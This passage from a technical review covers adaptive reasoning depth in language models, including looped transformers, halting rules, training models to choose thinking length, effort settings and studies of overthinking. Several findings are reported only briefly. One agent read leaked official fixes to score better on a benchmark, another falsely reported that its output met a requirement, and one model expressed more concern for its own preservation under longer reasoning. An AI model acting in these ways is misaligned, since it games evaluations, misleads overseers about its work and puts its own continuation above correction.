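| Standard | 46.3% | 45.7% | 6.06 | 43.7% | 4.11 |
| One extra clause | 23.5% | 24.1% | 6.00 | 23.0% | 4.11 |
| Two extra clauses | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.98 | 5.1% | 4.00 |

The questions became harder for the model, with accuracy at a fixed depth falling from 46% to 6%, but neither decider used more loops per token on the harder ones. The online version still nearly halved the loops while losing at most 2.6 points of accuracy, so a decider can save computation without adjusting its depth to the difficulty of each question.

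The average may be flat because an extra clause makes the solution longer without making any single token harder, and an average over answer tokens would not show the added length. The model may also have been unable to answer the hardest questions at any depth up to eight, in which case more steps would have increased the penalty without improving the answers. Depth was clearly related to difficulty on the synthetic tasks, but not on these questions.

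### Do ordinary transformers use more layers on harder problems?

An ordinary transformer runs every layer on every token, but it could finish the important work on an easy problem in fewer layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found no sign of this in Llama and Qwen models. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the later layers' outputs changed for the tokens that followed. From this they calculated the average position of the layers that mattered, which was no deeper for harder competition maths problems or for questions that combine more facts. The second half of the layers mostly refined the prediction of the current token.

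Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) partly disagree in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* Their Microsoft study used short family stories in which the model has to combine 2 to 10 relationships. For example, if Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, then Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. Every answer is a single token, which avoids the need to average over a long answer and possibly hide differences in depth.

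One test used each model's own output head to read out a prediction after every layer. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long stories. In several of the largest, including Llama 3.1 8B and a 14-billion-parameter Phi model, it began to rise several layers earlier for short stories. These readouts need some caution because the Phi model reached up to 50% accuracy on the longest stories at a middle layer but only 10% at the last, where its top choice was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect that the prompt was not in the format the model was trained to expect.

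The other test tracked how information moves between words. Curth and colleagues changed one relationship in a story, for example from "brother" to "uncle", and then copied a single hidden state from the model's run on the original story into its run on the changed story. If this restored the original answer, the copied state contained the information that mattered for that answer. In longer stories, information generally began to spread from the changed word at an earlier layer. It also tended to reach the last word earlier, but this second pattern disappeared in stories with more complicated relationships.

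They then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either by changing all the weights or by using LoRA, which kept the original weights and trained small additions to the attention parts. Models trained either way learned to solve new stories of the lengths used in training, but they differed in other ways.

| | LoRA | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers appear at later layers in longer stories | Little sign of it | Yes, especially in larger models |
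| More layers move information between words in longer stories | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy holds up on stories with 11 to 15 relationships | Yes | No |
| General language ability survives | Yes | No |

The models whose answers followed difficulty most clearly were the ones that failed on longer stories. Curth and colleagues suggest that these models had learned to use all their layers on the training stories, which left no spare layers for longer ones. LoRA's success may be less impressive than it looks, because the family trees have only three generations. Longer stories therefore contain more brothers and sisters, who often don't change the answer, and may offer other shortcuts.

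### Whether the extra steps produce the right answers

Giving a trained network different numbers of steps on the same input directly tests whether the extra steps improve its answers. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* reports such a test with small looped models that had learned to follow chains of facts. The models did poorly on chains longer than those in training when they ran the same number of loops as in training, but the same weights could solve longer chains with more loops. One model, trained with eight loops on chains of up to 16 facts, solved chains of up to 24 when given more loops. Only the number of loops had changed, so the extra loops caused the improvement.

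The benefit appeared only in models trained with more than four loops. As the loops continued, the correct answer's lead over its strongest rival grew to a peak and then shrank. The peak was lower for longer chains. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) describes an earlier remedy for this decline, which feeds the original input back in at every loop. This remedy did not solve the problem on chains of facts.

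Huginn's rule stopped once the prediction settled, which was often too soon because the prediction could be stable but still uncertain. When the rule also required low entropy, the number of loops followed difficulty, measured by the length of the chain, more closely, and the extra loops improved accuracy. In Popescu and colleagues' gated models, later exits did not always help.

### Inputs harder than those in training

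On the 23 algorithmic problems, ANIRA's accuracy fell sharply at input sizes that were not in its training data, even though its depth still scaled with size. Accuracy fell even at unseen sizes between those in training, so a shortage of loops cannot be the whole explanation. Moosa and colleagues conclude that the models learned separate solutions for particular sizes.

On arithmetic, both versions of ANIRA, a looped model of fixed depth and an ordinary transformer were almost perfect up to the training limit of 16 operations, but their accuracy dropped sharply beyond it. The online version of ANIRA declined more gradually, but its accuracy was still low on the longest expressions.

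Earlier work on images had given a more hopeful result. In *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels*, Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues (2023) added Graves's ACT to recurrent image networks. They note that PonderNet's test of extrapolation had covered only parity. In one task, the networks decided whether two discs lay at the ends of the same broken line, or contour, among distracting lines. In the other, they marked the route through a maze. They trained on contours of 9, 14 and 18 segments and on mazes of 9 × 9 and 15 × 15 cells.

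The number of steps rose with difficulty. LocRNN, a network modelled on the visual cortex, typically took 4 to 6 steps on contours of 9 segments and 9 steps on most contours of 21 or 24 segments. Longer routes through the unseen mazes also took more steps. The table gives accuracy on sizes absent from training. Guessing would score 50% on contours and almost 0% on mazes.

| Network and stopping rule | 21 segments | 24 segments | 19 × 19 mazes | 25 × 25 mazes |
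|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocRNN with ACT | 92.9% | 85.8% | 86.8% | 50.0% |
| ConvGRU with ACT | 82.6% | 74.1% | 75.1% | 46.9% |
| hConvGRU, same number of steps as in training | 64.2% | 58.4% | 16.2% | 5.3% |
| hConvGRU, stops when its state settles | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.3% | 21.4% |

Both networks with ACT did far better than chance on inputs they had never trained on, though accuracy fell as the mazes grew. The table does not show how much of this performance is due to ACT, because the networks without it have a different design. In hConvGRU, stopping when the state settled helped on mazes but reduced contour accuracy to chance.

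Mazes can also be harder in ways other than size. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested an earlier network, DT-Net, for which the user sets the number of steps. It had trained on 9 × 9 mazes, and with 3,000 steps it solved every test maze up to 99 × 99. But all these mazes started at a dead end. When the start could have several openings, accuracy fell to 72% even at 9 × 9, and more steps did not help. Accuracy also fell quickly when the mazes contained loops, and more steps did not help there either.

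On 98.8% of 143,000 mazes, DT-Net's outputs matched those of dead-end filling, a method that blocks off dead ends until only the route remains. Dead-end filling leaves loops in place, which explains why the network failed on mazes with loops. But the method works on mazes with several openings at the start, where the network also failed, so the network had learned only an approximation of it. When Knutson and colleagues retrained networks with even a small share of looped mazes, the networks handled loops much better but generalized no better to harder mazes.

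A settled hidden state is also an unreliable sign that a network has finished its work. On some mazes that DT-Net solved correctly, its state kept alternating between two points, so a rule that waits for the state to stop changing would never halt the computation.

Training that makes early exits accurate may also make a model generalize less well beyond its training range. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) found that a looped transformer generalized beyond its training range on a graph task where fixed-depth models barely did. Scoring its answer after every step, as many early-exit methods do, consistently weakened this generalization in networks with a width of 256 or more.

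## How language models learn when to write out their reasoning

The language models that most people use vary their reasoning depth by how many thinking tokens they write. Whether a model writes thinking tokens affects its depth much as a halting unit does, but it changes the amount of computation far more, since 2,000 thinking tokens take 2,000 more passes through all the layers.

Four mechanisms control this choice, and many systems combine them.

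| Mechanism | What makes the choice | When |
|---|---|---|
| Router | A separate classifier or model | Before the answering model starts |
| Self-chosen mode | The answering model, usually with its first token | At the start of the answer |
| Varying detail | A signal such as token confidence | Repeatedly during the answer |
| Effort setting | The user or the system | Before the start, though the model still adjusts to the question |

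### What a thinking token has to earn

Models learn to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program checks them, and training makes the tokens of the better answers more likely. If only correctness counts, the model has no reason to be brief. The simplest remedy is to charge for length:

reward = correctness − λ × number of tokens,

where correctness is 1 or 0 and λ is the price of a token. With λ at 0.00002, 2,000 thinking tokens cost 0.04. The table applies this price to three questions.

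| Question | Right without thinking | Right with thinking | Gain | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 97% | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Hard but solvable | 20% | 70% | 0.50 | 0.04 | +0.46 |
| Out of reach | 1% | 2% | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |

Thinking is worthwhile only if it raises accuracy by more than four percentage points, which it does on neither the easy question nor the hardest one. Its value depends on how much it improves the answer rather than on how difficult the question is.

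In *e1*, Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025) consider this formula the right way to judge a finished model but a poor way to train one. If a model solves a question 30% of the time with 20,000 tokens and never with fewer, its average reward is 0.30 minus a token penalty of 0.40, or −0.10, so it does better by giving up. It then never gets the practice that might have taught it to solve the question in 5,000 tokens. On easy questions, the penalty has hardly any effect, because cutting an answer from 300 tokens to 200 adds only 0.002 to the reward. Most published methods replace the fixed penalty per token with something that adapts to the question.

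### Routers

A router sends each request to a fast model or a reasoning model, or to one of two modes of the same model. OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router in August 2025. According to the launch announcement, the router based its choice on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools needed and explicit requests to think hard, and it kept learning from signals such as users switching models manually. In July 2026, Raschka could no longer find the resulting Auto mode in the interface and suspected that OpenAI had removed it because it was "more miss than hit" (*Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*).

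A separate router may lack information about what the answering model can do. In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) asked a general 7-billion-parameter model to judge which maths questions needed a reasoning model. It chose the reasoning model for fewer than half of a set of olympiad problems, although the set was so hard that the reasoning model solved only 28% of it. *ThinkSwitcher* (2025) addresses this by using the answering model's own results. It samples several short and several long answers to each training question and trains the switch to predict the share of right answers in each mode, which gives the two accuracies that the token-price calculation needs.

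### Models that choose their own mode

Anthropic introduced what it calls adaptive thinking with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model itself chooses on each request whether to think and for how long, and an effort setting makes it more or less likely to think.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, showed one way to train such a choice. They started with models that always think. Giving such a model an empty thinking section makes it answer directly, and on the easier problems in a set of competition maths this did about as well as thinking. Training then scores each attempt as

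score = correctness + δ if the model skipped thinking − r,

where r is the original model's average correctness on that question. The bonus δ takes the place of the price per token. Training favours a direct answer only if its accuracy is less than δ below the accuracy with thinking, and less than δ below the original model's. With δ at 0.05, the easy question in the table gets a direct answer and the hard but solvable one gets thinking. The bonus works as a dial: raising δ from 0 to 0.1 increased the share of olympiad problems that a small model answered directly from 0.2% to 83.5%.

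This training can easily produce a model that always thinks. The original model practically never skips thinking, so the reward has almost no direct answers to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues therefore force the first token during training. Half the attempts begin with the marker that closes the thinking section, and half begin with an ordinary opening word such as "Alright", so the model practises both modes until the end of training, even if one looks worse early on. With forcing, answers to the competition problems fell below 2,000 tokens, whereas without it they shortened only to about 3,500 before growing again.

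Thinkless makes the choice explicit with two control tokens, one for a short answer and one for thinking. The model first learns to imitate long answers from a large reasoning model and short ones from a small maths model. It gets both for every question, so it starts out about equally likely to use either style. *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* (2025) also fine-tunes a model on both modes before reinforcement learning. In Thinkless, the reward in the second stage is

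- 1 for a right short answer,
- 1 − γ for a right answer with thinking,
- −1 for a wrong answer in either mode.

If short answers are right with probability p and long ones with probability q, their expected rewards are 2p − 1 and (2 − γ)q − 1. Thinking therefore pays when

q / p > 2 / (2 − γ).

With γ at 0.2, for example, thinking has to multiply accuracy by at least 1.11. Thinkless's preference depends on the ratio between accuracy with and without thinking, while AdaptThink's depends on the difference, so they treat out-of-reach questions differently. Raising accuracy from 1% to 2% adds only one percentage point but doubles the accuracy, so Thinkless rewards it for every γ below 1. This may partly explain why a Thinkless model thought on every olympiad problem, while an AdaptThink model trained from the same small model skipped thinking on 40% of them.

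A model that starts out equally likely to use either mode can still abandon one of them during training. Fang and colleagues trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. Standard GRPO also averages the training signal over all the tokens in an answer. The control token, which selects the mode, therefore has 1/501 of the weight in an answer of 500 further tokens, but only 1/5,001 in an answer of 5,000. As a result, the model learns which mode to choose mostly from how its short answers did. Within 120 updates, it had almost stopped producing long answers, however hard the question was.

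The fix gives the control token a constant weight, regardless of the answer's length, and averages the rest of the answer separately. With a weight of 0.001, the model at first thought more often, because long answers were more accurate. As its short answers improved, it used them for more questions. With a weight of 0.5, the model settled on its choices too quickly and assigned some questions to thinking before it had learned to answer them briefly.

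Reinforcement learning rewards right answers, so a model that skips the thinking section may also start to reason in the answer instead. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this in direct answers, such as the words "Wait" and "Alternatively". In their 7-billion-parameter model, the share of direct answers with such words rose from 0.9% to 4.2% after training. They suggest giving these answers no reward. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3 models also produce such words with thinking switched off. Counting only the tokens in the thinking section can therefore understate how much a model reasons.

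Two modes offer only a coarse choice. *Don't Overthink It* (2025), a survey of efficient reasoning, describes methods with three or more. Other methods have the model think about every question but teach it how much to write.

### Penalties that depend on the question

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAST*, give each question its own length budget, based on 20 sampled answers:

budget = p × (average length of the right answers) + (1 − p) × (maximum length),

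where p is the share of answers that were right. The budget is close to the usual length of a right answer if the model nearly always succeeds, and close to the maximum if it nearly always fails. Each answer then gets a score that depends on how far it is over or under budget. With x = (length − budget) / budget,

score of a right answer = 0.5 − 0.5x, but at least 0.1,

score of a wrong answer = 0.9x − 0.1, but at most −0.1.

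The table works this out for two made-up questions and a maximum of 4,096 tokens.

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 20 | 18 | 4 |
| Average length of the right answers | 800 | 2,500 |
| Budget | 1,130 | 3,777 |
| Score of a right answer with 2,000 tokens | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Score of a wrong answer with 2,000 tokens | −0.10 | −0.52 |

A correct answer of 2,000 tokens is longer than necessary for the easy question but short for the hard one. A wrong answer of that length scores much worse on the hard question than on the easy one, because the model stopped with almost half its token budget unused.

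Shen and colleagues use the scores to build pairs of answers, and train the model to prefer the better one in each pair. If both answers are right, the better one is the shorter, and if both are wrong, it is the longer. On competition maths, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on pairs of right answers wrote 60% less but lost about three points of accuracy. Trained only on pairs of wrong answers, it gained about one point and wrote 18% more. Trained on both kinds of pair, it wrote 18% less and was about as accurate as before.

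However, the budget depends on how difficult the question is, not on how much thinking helps. If all 20 answers are wrong, the budget equals the maximum length, and training pushes the model to write more even though nothing suggests that this would help. A fixed penalty per token has the opposite problem because it encourages the model to give up.

Adaptive Effort Control, the method that Kleinman and colleagues propose, measures each answer against the model's own successes. The prompt ends with a request such as to spend 40% effort. The model makes 16 attempts, and a right answer earns its reward only if

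length < r × 2.5 × (average length of the right answers),

where r is the requested effort, from 0.2 to 1. At 40% effort the limit equals the current average, and at 20% it is half the average. If right answers average 1,000 tokens on one question and 8,000 on another, the limits at 20% effort are 500 and 4,000. The pressure to shorten is thus the same in proportion on easy and hard questions. It also continues throughout training, because the limit falls as the right answers get shorter. If none of the attempts is right, there is no limit, so the model can keep exploring.

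This also makes the control easier to use than setting a token count, which requires knowing in advance how hard the question is. Early in training, the models wrote about the same amount at every effort level, so they had to learn what the percentage meant. By the end of training, their reasoning on maths was about a third of its original length, with no loss of accuracy. Kleinman and colleagues trained only on maths, but the effort control also worked on law-school entrance questions and general exam questions.

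### Changing the level of detail within an answer

A long solution usually contains both difficult decisions and routine arithmetic. In *MixReasoning*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2025) let a model write out the difficult decisions in detail and the arithmetic briefly. They train a small LoRA adapter on short correct solutions, so the model reasons concisely when the adapter is on and at its usual length when it is off.

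The signal for switching is the model's confidence in its next token, calculated as

c = −(1/k) × Σ ln p,

where the sum runs over the k most probable tokens. This is high when one token dominates, because the others then have very small probabilities. With k at 2, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 give 1.97, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69. Single tokens are too erratic to use alone, so the method averages c over a window of recent tokens.

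1. The model starts to write, and the system tracks the average confidence.
2. If the average falls below a low threshold while the adapter is on, the system turns the adapter off, deletes the latest window of text and has the model write it again in detail.
3. If the average rises above a higher threshold, the adapter comes back on.
4. After each switch, the model has to stay in the new mode for at least one window, which prevents rapid switching back and forth.

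The low-confidence stretches tended to be planning, checking and key calculations. Across four models and four sets of questions, the answers became 13% to 49% shorter with little change in accuracy. Keeping the adapter on throughout shortened them further but made them much less accurate on the hardest problems.

Reinforcement learning cannot make this switch collapse, because the switch is a fixed rule, not learned. But like early exits based on confidence, it triggers no extra reasoning when the model is confidently wrong. Switching also creates gaps in the key–value cache, as early exits do, because entries computed with the adapter on do not fit the model with it off. Filling these gaps takes little time because the tokens already exist and the model can process them in parallel. Lu and colleagues put the delay at roughly the time to generate one or two tokens.

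### How developers build effort settings

In gpt-oss, the open models that OpenAI released in 2025, a line in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) sets reasoning effort to low, medium or high. This works because training has taught the model what the words mean, so adding the line to an arbitrary model would not have the same effect. OpenAI has not disclosed that training. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that the smaller gpt-oss model did better with high effort on the hardest third of a set of puzzles, but not on the easiest third. Other developers have disclosed more about their training, and Raschka compares their technical reports.

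Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, takes an effort level between 0 and 1. During reinforcement learning, the system message contained this number, and the penalty per token was higher for low effort than for high effort. The company has not published the penalties. For the easy question in the first table, thinking used 2,000 tokens and raised accuracy from 95% to 97%. If high effort lowered the penalty per token from 0.00002 to 0.000005, the total penalty would fall from 0.04 to 0.01. This is less than the 0.02 gain in accuracy, so thinking would increase the expected reward.

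DeepSeek-V4 combines specialists into one model with three modes: non-thinking, high and max. According to Raschka, DeepSeek trained the specialists for these modes with different length penalties and context windows (limits on the total amount of text). The max specialist had a milder penalty and a larger window than the high one, and its system prompt included an instruction to use maximum effort and take no shortcuts. In its own reasoning tests, DeepSeek set the windows for the three modes to 8,000, 128,000 and 384,000 tokens.

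*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains how the company merged its specialists. A single student model writes its own answers, and training pulls its probabilities for each next token towards those of the specialists. The loss is

loss = Σ wᵢ × KL(student ‖ specialist i),

where wᵢ is the weight of each specialist. More than ten specialists took part, including ones for subjects such as maths and programming, but DeepSeek has not disclosed exactly how the effort modes fit among them. Since the student learns from its own text, it gets feedback on the kinds of answer it actually writes.

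DeepSeek also describes how training can accidentally change answer lengths. Its computing cluster sometimes interrupts a model in the middle of an answer. Restarting interrupted answers from scratch would favour short ones, because they are more likely to finish before another interruption, and the model would learn to write less. The system therefore saves every token and resumes the answer where it stopped.

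*Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes reinforcement learning at several effort levels. Raschka explains that the developers first estimate a token budget for each training problem. On simple tasks with a checkable answer, the model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer within the budget, 0 for a wrong answer within the budget, and −1 for any answer over it. The budget is therefore close to a hard limit, because a right answer that is too long scores worse than a short wrong answer.

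Moonshot trained a max-effort specialist with large budgets, then lowered the budgets to produce high- and low-effort versions. It did this separately for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, and distilled the nine specialists into one model. Kimi (2026) launched K3 in July with max effort as the default and said the other two levels would follow. By August, NVIDIA (2026) listed all three as available.

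A tight budget can also make a model worse at using long reasoning when it is available. To counter this, Moonshot trained its earlier Kimi K2.5 with a method called Toggle, which alternated between phases with a budget for each problem and phases with only the usual maximum length. Moonshot set the budget from the lengths of correct answers and applied it only once the model solved the problem often enough. In a test on another Kimi model, Toggle cut token use by 25% to 30% with little change in scores.

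A server can also set a budget for reasoning and close the thinking section when the model reaches it. Qwen3, from Alibaba, supports this. The server stops the reasoning, inserts an instruction to stop thinking, and lets the model write its answer. Qwen3's developers had trained it on a mixture of examples with reasoning and examples with an empty thinking section, which taught it to switch thinking on and off. They had not trained it to answer after incomplete reasoning, but it could do so anyway.

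NVIDIA directly trained Nemotron 3 Ultra to answer when its reasoning is cut short. The developers cut reasoning texts at random points, inserted the marker that ends the thinking section, and kept the original final answers. They left the inserted marker out of the loss so that the model learned to answer after an interruption without learning to stop at random points itself. Nemotron also has a medium-effort mode, which it first learned from texts that gpt-oss wrote at medium effort. Users can combine this mode, which affects how the model reasons from the start, with a hard budget that only determines where the reasoning has to end.

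The same setting can mean different amounts of computation in different models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses a scale from 1 to 100, according to the prompt format reproduced in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026), but 75 on that scale doesn't necessarily equal 0.75 in Inkling. Even within one model, a lower setting doesn't always produce less text. In a small pilot in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model wrote a median of 20,000 thinking tokens at its low setting and 16,000 at medium. At its highest setting, outside the pilot, the median was 82,000.

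## When longer written reasoning helps, wastes or harms

Users have to choose an effort setting before knowing whether more reasoning will help, and even when the answer is right, they don't know whether a lower setting would have found it. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) therefore compare reasoning effort to a credence good, such as a car repair whose necessity the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. They ran eight models on the same tasks at several effort settings to find out how the extra effort changed the results.

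Two of the four benchmarks, AIME 2026 (competition maths) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), take a single answer per attempt. In the other two, Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software), the model works as an agent, issuing commands and reading the results over many calls.

### What a higher setting gains and loses

The table gives the success rate of GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, at each setting. "Xhigh" is the highest setting Sun and colleagues tested on this model.

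| Benchmark | None | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 55.3% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4% | 91.0% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | 66.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, original | 65.9% | 61.4% | 72.7% | 72.7% | 77.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | 43.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% | 61.4% | 59.1% |

The models usually solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but they also failed some tasks they had solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to xhigh effort on Terminal-Bench, it gained five tasks and lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. All eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest.

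Chance alone can produce such reversals, because each agent task ran only once per setting. Suppose a model solves a task 60% of the time at one setting and 70% of the time at a higher one. With one run at each, it has an 18% chance (0.6 × 0.3) of succeeding at the lower setting and failing at the higher, even though the higher setting is better. Sun and colleagues also analysed 113 software tasks with four runs per setting, and counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. Claude Sonnet 5 still gained seven tasks and lost twelve between high and xhigh. But they report that reversals occurred at rates comparable to chance, so the results do not establish that more effort makes a model worse at any particular task. A single run at a high setting can still fail a task that a lower setting would have solved.

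The two SWE-Bench Pro rows differ because the original test leaked answers. The history stored with each piece of software could contain the official fix, and GPT-5.6-sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the 16-point gain from low to xhigh disappeared, so this model had mostly used the extra effort to search more thoroughly for the answer. Results for the other models on the corrected test were mixed: from low effort to maximum, Kimi K3 rose from 54.5% to 70.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 54.5% to 72.7%, but Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 56.8% at low effort to 50.0% at xhigh. With only 44 tasks, a single task changes a score by 2.3 points.

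### The price of easy tasks

When a model solved a task at every setting, extra effort could not improve the result, yet the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. If models adjusted their reasoning to the task, the settings would cost about the same on such tasks. The 42-fold difference is the extreme case. On Terminal-Bench, the cost rose 2.5 times for GPT-5.6-sol and 3 times for Claude Sonnet 5.

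At higher effort, agents cost more because they write more in each call and make more calls, each of which reprocesses the whole history. On tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro that were always solved, GPT-5.6-sol made 14.7 calls at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh, and the average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Much of the extra work was checking. On Terminal-Bench tasks that it passed either way, Claude Sonnet 5 made nearly twice as many checks at its highest setting.

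Turning reasoning off does not reliably save money either. On one set of tasks that were always solved, the small GPT-5.6-luna needed 21.5 calls without reasoning, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

### Choosing the setting before or after an attempt

Sun and colleagues also asked models to choose their own effort. They gave each model the task description and the available levels, and told it to pick the lowest level that would still solve the task. These choices had no consistent advantage over random ones in cost or accuracy. Routers for looped models had a similar weakness when they set the depth before the loop started.

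The alternative, which Sun and colleagues call naïve laddering, starts at the lowest reasoning setting and makes a fresh attempt at the highest only if the first fails a correctness check. It matched or beat the highest setting's success rate for every model on every benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate rose from 83.0% when always using the highest setting to 88.6% with laddering, and its cost fell by 17%.

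The success rates are less impressive than they sound. Sun and colleagues reconstructed the policy from runs they already had, so laddering gets credit for every task that either the low or the top run solved. It therefore cannot score below the top run alone. The savings are more informative, and they depend on how often the cheap attempt works. If a low-effort attempt costs c₁ and succeeds with probability p, and a top-effort attempt costs c₂, then

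expected cost of laddering = c₁ + (1 − p) × c₂,

which is less than c₂ only if p is greater than c₁/c₂. When top effort costs four times as much, the cheap attempt has to succeed more than a quarter of the time, and more often still if the tasks that need a retry are the expensive ones. On Terminal-Bench, laddering raised costs for four of the eight models, by 88% in the case of DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

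A fairer comparison gives every policy a second attempt after a failure. The table shows this comparison for the 113 software tasks, with the average cost per task.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then top | Top, then top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
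| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

Making two attempts at top effort solves the most problems. Compared with laddering, which starts at low effort, it adds only three points for GPT-5.6-sol and costs 59% more. For GPT-5.6-luna it adds over 13 points, because that model's low-effort attempts almost never succeed and laddering therefore wastes the first try.

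These savings require a reliable check from outside the model, which in these experiments was the benchmark's own grader. For maths and science questions, having such a grader amounts to already having the answer, so the median savings of 25% and 41% on those benchmarks are mostly theoretical. Software with good tests is a more realistic case. A model's assessment of its own work is a poor substitute for an outside check. On one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest setting reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the grader's check of that requirement.

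### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks that models get wrong more often when they reason for longer. In the simplest, the model has to count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange. The answer is always two, but the prompt also contains irrelevant probabilities or computer code.

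The experimenters varied the length of reasoning in two ways that support different conclusions. First, they asked for a particular amount of reasoning. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but with longer reasoning its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% on questions containing irrelevant mathematics and to about 80% on questions containing irrelevant code. Because the experimenters set the length, this is good evidence that longer reasoning caused the errors. Second, they sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. When questions contained five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. But a model may also write more because it is already confused, and R1 showed no such fall when the prompt set the length.

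In their written reasoning, models often considered the simple answer, then returned to the distractors and tried to use everything in the prompt, which may explain the errors. In a grade-prediction task, longer reasoning led some models to shift from sensible assumptions to plausible but irrelevant features, and a few worked examples largely fixed this. OpenAI's o3 resisted most distractors but did badly when a trivial question resembled a famous paradox. Gema and colleagues suspect that it treated the familiar framing as a sign of difficulty. Longer reasoning also led Claude Sonnet 4 to express more concern for its own preservation when answering questions about safety.

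These tasks are unusual by design, and the same models stayed highly accurate on standard arithmetic tests as they reasoned for longer. On harder questions, accuracy tends to rise and then fall with longer reasoning. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 41.4% on GPQA Diamond with a budget of 2,000 tokens, 55.6% with 10,000 and 53.1% with 16,000. Changes from right to wrong answers were about a quarter as common as changes from wrong to right at 2,000 tokens, but nearly three times as common at 16,000.

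Extra reasoning seems to be wasted more often than it does harm. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports that in six open models, about 64% of thinking tokens came after the point of highest measured accuracy, and most of the later steps left accuracy unchanged. This is an oracle figure, which relies on knowing the correct answers, so a deployed stopping rule could save only part of it.

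Whether longer reasoning helps also depends on the kind of question. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested two Claude models with and without extended thinking. On questions that careful reading could answer, thinking cut Opus 4.6's error rate from 3.7% to 1.7%. On questions about what would happen next, it raised the rate of invented answers from 20.1% to 25.2%, perhaps because a longer simulation leaves more room to make up intermediate events. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that thinking models beat their ordinary counterparts on four of six benchmarks, often because they recovered from mistakes, but did worse on a logic test that mostly rewards pattern matching.

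*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes two explanations for the rise and fall. Each further step may add a chance of error that depends on how hard the step is, or the errors may come from the model's limited attention capacity as the text grows.

### Apple's puzzles and the dispute over them

The best-known evidence that extra reasoning helps only up to a point comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They used four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 and 8 need 255.

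"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, V3. On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, thinking helped. On large ones, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. The reasoning models at first used more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, but used fewer as they approached the size at which their accuracy collapsed, even though most of their token budget was still available.

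Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the test measured the ability to write out long answers more than the ability to reason. Some models wrote that they were stopping to avoid an overlong answer, and the grader counted this as failure. The River Crossing puzzle had no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that held three, but models still lost marks for not solving it. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

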